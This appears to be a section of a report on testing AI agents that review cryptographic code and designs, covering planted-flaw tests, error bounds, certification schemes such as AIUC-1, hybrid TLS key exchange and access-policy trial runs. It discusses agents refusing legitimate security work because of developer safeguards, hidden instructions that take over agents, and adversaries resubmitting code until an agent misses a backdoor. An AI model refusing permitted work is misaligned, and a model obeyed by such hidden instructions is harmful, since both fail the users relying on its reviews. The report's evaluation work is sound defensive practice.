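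The company should attack every planted flaw itself and confirm that the same attack fails on the control. Otherwise a case may contain an accidental fault, as some of the weakened schemes in CryptanalysisBench did. Testers also tend to plant flaws they already know well. The company can add less predictable cases by restoring old bugs from its own repair records, as Valsorda did with two bugs in his ML-DSA code.

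The test cases have to stay private. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the company should check whether the supplier may train on what it receives, because a later model could then have been trained on the answers. The cases should also be newer than the model's training data. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues recommend adding attacks soon after they are published, and call this the cleanest way to measure whether a model can rediscover an attack. Such a case loses its value once a model has been trained on the publication, so the company needs a steady supply of new ones.

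### Marking the answers

The company should run the agent's output or check it with a solver whenever it can. If neither is possible, two experts should each write down a verdict before they see the agent's answer or each other's verdicts.

Two experts can agree on most designs by chance. If each calls 80% of the designs sound, they would agree on 68% even if they judged at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on only 75%, their verdicts are a weak basis for marking an agent. When they still disagree after discussing a case, the company should leave it out of the score.

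The agent should attempt each case several times, because its results vary. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it failed 12 of the 119 Tier 2 tasks that it had solved in two. More time can't make a task harder, and the researchers attributed these failures to chance.

When an agent is tested several times on the same case, the scoring rule should suit the agent's job. Fluri and colleagues counted a scheme as broken if either of two runs succeeded, which makes sense for an attacker, who needs to succeed only once, but not for a reviewer, who has to be right every time. An agent that catches a certain flaw in 70% of its runs will catch it at least once in two runs 91% of the time, but in both runs only 49% of the time. If the company plans to use a single review per program, it should count a case as failed when any run misses the flaw.

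The company should also record abstentions separately. An agent that answers "I'm not sure" to everything never makes a serious error, but it does no useful work. If an agent abstains on 40 of 100 programs and makes three mistakes on the other 60, its error rate is 5% on the programs it judged, and people still have to review the 40 it skipped. If the agent states its confidence in each answer, the company can also measure its calibration.

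Any change of model or harness calls for a new test, even if the new version is better overall. Opus 4.8 broke more Tier 1 schemes than Opus 4.7 but failed on three that the older model had broken. Sonnet 5 failed on two schemes that Sonnet 4.6 had broken. The company should compare versions case by case and ask its supplier for a fixed version that won't change without notice. If the change is a new tool or document, a paired test will show what it contributes.

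### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the agent makes no serious error in 300 independent cases. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An agent with an error rate of 1% or more would pass less than one time in twenty, so the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives approximately the same bound.

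The test is much weaker against rarer errors:

| True error rate | Chance of 300 clean cases | Clean cases needed to rule it out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | About 30,000 |

An agent that misses one flaw in 1,000 would probably pass testing. If a large company then used it to check 5,000 flawed programs a year, it would miss about five, and one of those may be enough to cause a disaster.

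Only cases in which the worst mistake is possible count towards the 300. If the company divides 300 cases equally among the four kinds, it has 75 planted flaws, and even if the agent finds them all, the upper bound on its rate of missed flaws is still 3.9%. The cases must also be independent. Thirty programs in ten slightly different versions each make 300 files, but if the agent treats all versions of a program alike, the company has tested only 30 cases and the bound is 9.5%. Running the same case ten times doesn't create new cases either.

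Choosing among several agents also weakens the result. If five agents each have an error rate of 1% and their results are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them will get through 300 cases without an error. The company should test the chosen agent again on new cases. It should do the same after repairing an agent that failed, because the repair may work only on the cases that exposed the fault.

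The bound also applies only to work like the cases in the test. If those cases are all web services, the result is weak evidence of how the agent will perform on smart cards. It is even weaker evidence of how the agent will perform against a dishonest programmer who looks for its weakest point and can keep submitting code until it misses a backdoor, because the bound describes only average performance.

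### When safeguards block the test

Safeguards that make it harder for criminals to use a model for attacks can also make such a test impossible for outsiders, as Fluri and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Results for other models are no substitute, since even successive versions of Opus failed on different schemes.

The payments company could face the same problem, because a request to prove a flaw with a working attack looks much like a request from a criminal. It could instead ask the agent to point to the faulty line. That is enough to check the agent on planted flaws, because the company knows where they are, but it wouldn't show whether a flaw it reports in real code is genuine.

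The company should count refusals separately from abstentions, since an agent may refuse because of the developer's rules and not because it doubts its answer about the program. If the developer offers special access with fewer safeguards, the company should repeat part of the test on the version its staff will use, because an agent that finds every flaw without the safeguards may refuse much of the work when they are on.

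### What certificates cover

NIST and its Canadian counterpart run a programme that validates cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption and signing. Accredited independent laboratories test each module against the FIPS 140 standard. An automated system also checks whether a program computes the approved algorithms correctly. By March 2026 the system had validated 91 implementations of ML-KEM and 81 of ML-DSA, according to Regenscheid (2026). US federal agencies that need encryption must use validated modules, and NIST treats data protected by unvalidated ones as if it were unencrypted.

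A validation covers a particular version of the module and, where relevant, the environment in which it runs, but not the product around it. NIST explains that nobody has checked whether a product uses its validated module correctly. An agent could therefore write a program that calls a validated module with a hard-coded key, and the module's certificate would remain valid. The phrase "FIPS 140-3 compliant" gives even less assurance, because it means only that the vendor believes its product meets the requirements.

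These rules also make a useful test question. Under NIST's timetable, agencies could use modules certified to the older FIPS 140-2 standard in new systems only until 21 September 2026. An agent that relies on older documents may still recommend such a module for a new system after that date.

At least one scheme, AIUC-1, certifies AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Its more than 50 requirements cover risks such as unauthorised actions and hidden instructions that take over an agent. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. The standards company BSI audits how the provider manages its AI, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Since June 2026, providers can display the certificate in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation.

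In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser treats the certificate as useful evidence but points out that AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the certified agents. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. The vendor also chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions the audit included.

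Zeltser distinguishes this from ISO 42001, which certifies how an organisation manages AI, not how an agent behaves. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) offers research and voluntary guidelines, and its description doesn't mention certification. No organisation appears to certify that an agent's cryptography or zero-trust designs are correct. A certificate may help a buyer judge whether outsiders could manipulate an agent, but the buyer still has to test the quality of the agent's work.

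### Hybrid schemes: two locks on one connection

Some errors will get past any test, so the system should limit the harm they can do. Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron (2026), in *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3*, describe one way to do this for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The two sides use several key-exchange methods at once and combine the results. The IETF, which sets internet standards, has specified a version called X25519MLKEM768. It pairs ML-KEM with X25519, an older method based on elliptic curves:

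1. The browser sends the server two public keys, one for each method.
2. The server replies with an ML-KEM ciphertext and its own X25519 public key.
3. Both sides can now compute two shared secrets of 32 bytes each.
4. They join the secrets into a string of 64 bytes and use a hash function to derive the connection's keys from the whole string.

An attacker who has broken ML-KEM knows 32 of the 64 bytes. The other 32 have about 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and each one gives different keys, so the attacker can't read any of the traffic without also breaking the other method for the same connection. If the browser instead encrypted half of its data under each secret, breaking one method would expose half of the data.

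The same protection covers mistakes in the code. If an agent's ML-KEM program leaks its secret but the X25519 program is sound, an attacker without a quantum computer still can't read the traffic. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* describes the hybrid as the safer choice in case of an unexpected breakthrough against ML-KEM. A 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog argues against dropping hybrids, which it describes as adding little overhead and already widely deployed.

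A large quantum computer could break X25519, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the connection. The two can also fail together if one faulty random-number generator supplies both, or if an agent made the same mistake in both programs.

Signing a message with two schemes protects against a flaw in one of them only if the recipient requires both signatures to be valid. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) discusses this approach, using an elliptic-curve scheme and a post-quantum one. Suppose the program implementing each scheme has a 2% chance of a flaw that allows forgery, and the flaws are independent. The chance that an attacker can forge a message is 0.04% if the recipient requires both signatures, but almost 4% if the recipient accepts either, which is worse than using one scheme.

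Hybrids are common in browsers but less common on origin servers, the machines that hold the websites themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that 73% of people's browser connections to Cloudflare already use post-quantum encryption, but only 18% of origin servers support it.

### Algorithms that can be replaced

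An organisation should be able to replace a failed algorithm without rebuilding everything that uses it, and CIRG recommends designing systems this way. HAWK's sudden withdrawal shows why this is needed, and attacks on older algorithms are also improving. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a 23 November paper that used AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient.

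Replacing a cryptographic algorithm is slow when every program has its own cryptography. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, this is one reason such changes can take years, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum algorithms. An agent can reduce the problem by writing code that calls a shared library and labels all stored data with the algorithm that protects it. The organisation can then rehearse a change and measure how long it takes.

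The choice of algorithm also needs protection. An attacker who can edit the setting that selects the algorithm, or make two computers use an older one, can exploit a design that allows algorithms to be replaced. The system should accept only algorithms on an approved list, and its owner should remove broken ones from that list.

The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that the algorithms for firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the chips that check a device's software at start-up, may be hard to update throughout the device's life. An agent's mistake there could last until somebody replaces the hardware, so these designs deserve the strictest review. Replacement also can't protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded, whereas a hybrid scheme, which combines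 algorithms, keeps that traffic safe as long as one of them remains unbroken.

### Trial runs of an access policy

An access policy that refuses requests by default limits the harm if an agent omits a rule, but not if it writes one that is too broad. The owner of sensitive data can therefore add a few prohibitions that the agent can't edit, such as a Cedar `forbid` rule on the salary files.

A company can also try out a new policy on requests from the past before it takes effect. Suppose it has a log of 500,000 requests from the last 90 days. It runs each one through the old policy and the new one:

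| Old policy | New policy | Requests | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | 484,000 | None |
| Refuse | Refuse | 15,700 | None |
| Allow | Refuse | 260 | Ask the users whether they still need this access |
| Refuse | Allow | 40 | Ask the owner whether to permit it |

People have to review only 300 requests. The log must include each user's role and each device's state at the time of the request, because their current values could lead to a different decision.

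The method is good at finding access that people need but the new policy would block. But a request made once a year has only about a 25% chance of appearing in a 90-day log. The company can catch more of these requests by running the new policy alongside the old one for a few months and recording the new policy's decisions without enforcing them.

A trial run is much less reliable at finding excessive access. It would miss the faulty wildcard `project-*` if no analyst had ever tried to open the payroll files, so the company should use a solver as well.

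### Tasks, checks and remaining risks

| Task | Check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find an attack that a computer can run | Rerun it against fresh secrets | It exploits a bug in one program and says nothing about the scheme |
| Find an attack too large to run | Run the parts, and have experts read the argument | A miscount in the total work |
| Write a security proof | Proof assistant, with an expert reading the definitions and the theorem | The wrong security game or a loose bound |
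| Design a new scheme | Proof, followed by years of public attempts to break it | An attack that nobody has thought of |
| Choose algorithms and key sizes | Current standards and an expert's review | A later attack on the chosen algorithm |
| Write cryptographic code | Test vectors, differential tests and timing analysis | Misuse by the program that calls it |
| Review code or a design | Private test with planted flaws and sound controls | Rare errors, and flaws unlike those in the test |
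| Write an access policy | Solver, then a trial run on logged requests | An approved boundary that doesn't match what the owner wanted |
| Plan the connections in a network | Reachability analyser | Machines and accounts missing from the map |
| Plan a whole zero-trust architecture | Two independent experts and trial shutdowns | An assumption that both experts share |
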